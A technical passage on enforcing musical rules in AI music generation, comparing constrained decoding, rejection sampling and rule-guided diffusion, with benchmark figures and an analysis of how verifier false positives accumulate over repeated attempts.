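The program can enforce some rules using only the notes so far, such as keeping a melody within a pitch range by blocking every note outside it. Other rules require looking ahead. In 3/4 time, a bar that already contains five eighth notes has room for only one more, so the program blocks anything longer. For a tune of exactly eight bars ending on E, it also has to count the bars and block any choice that makes the required ending impossible. If the program tracks these conditions correctly and the model has room to finish, every completed tune obeys the rules.

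Constrained decoding can distort the music. Suppose a model opens with phrase A 90% of the time and phrase B 10% of the time, and follows the rule after 1% of A openings and 90% of B openings. Since both openings can still lead to a valid tune, constrained decoding leaves them at 90% and 10%. Most tunes then begin with A and continue in ways that were unlikely under the model. With rejection sampling, only about 9% of the accepted tunes would begin with A.

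Constrained decoding also requires knowing how each token affects whether the output follows the rule. This is possible with written notes, but a token in an audio generator may represent a fraction of a second of sound, with no clear effect on the key or tempo of the finished clip.

### Rule-guided diffusion

Diffusion models produce all parts of a piece together, so there is no next token to block. Huang, Ghatare and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion*, steer the process by choosing among random alternatives at each step. Their method generates several slightly less noisy versions of the piece, estimates the finished music each would lead to, and continues from the version whose estimate has the smallest error under the rule.

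The method needs only the rule's score, not its gradient, so the rule can be an ordinary program that counts notes or identifies chords. It also works with an existing generator without retraining. With the default settings, it guides 750 steps and compares 16 versions at each, so a single piece requires 12,000 checks.

Huang and colleagues tested it on piano music, using targets from 200 real pieces. The share of chords that didn't match the target fell from 83% without guidance to 27% with it. Errors in note density also fell sharply but did not disappear, as the next table shows. The overlap column measures how closely the music resembles the real pieces in seven respects, such as pitch range.

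| Versions compared at each step | Density error | Overlap with real music | Seconds for four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.486 | 0.918 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.895 | 278 |
| 8 | 0.214 | 0.877 | 532 |
| 16 | 0.131 | 0.880 | 1,243 |
| 4, with a trained classifier | 0.151 | 0.906 | 302 |

Comparing 16 versions took almost 50 times as long as generating without guidance, and the music became less typical. The team suggests that guidance can over-optimise one property at the expense of others, for example by getting the number of notes right without regard to their pitch. In the last row, a classifier trained to predict note density provides rough guidance before the choice among versions. This combination gave nearly the same accuracy as comparing 16 versions, in a quarter of the time.

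When the method had to satisfy rules for chords, note density and pitch content together, the chord error rose from 27% to 45%. Adding classifiers brought it back down to 28%.

Choosing the best of the 16 versions can't guarantee compliance, because all 16 may break the rule. A system that treats the rule as a hard constraint would still have to check the finished piece and reject it if it fails.

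### What verifier errors do to a filter

A filter can only guarantee that its outputs pass the verifier, and false positives make up a larger share of those outputs when few clips comply. Extra attempts make the problem worse on the hardest prompts. If a model can never satisfy a request and the verifier has an independent 5% chance of accepting each non-compliant clip, the system will deliver a non-compliant clip as a success 34% of the time with eight attempts and 96% of the time with 64. Rule-guided diffusion carries a similar risk because it repeatedly selects whatever the rule program scores best, even when the score is wrong. Constrained decoding doesn't rely on a separate test, but an error in its program lets through the same violation every time.
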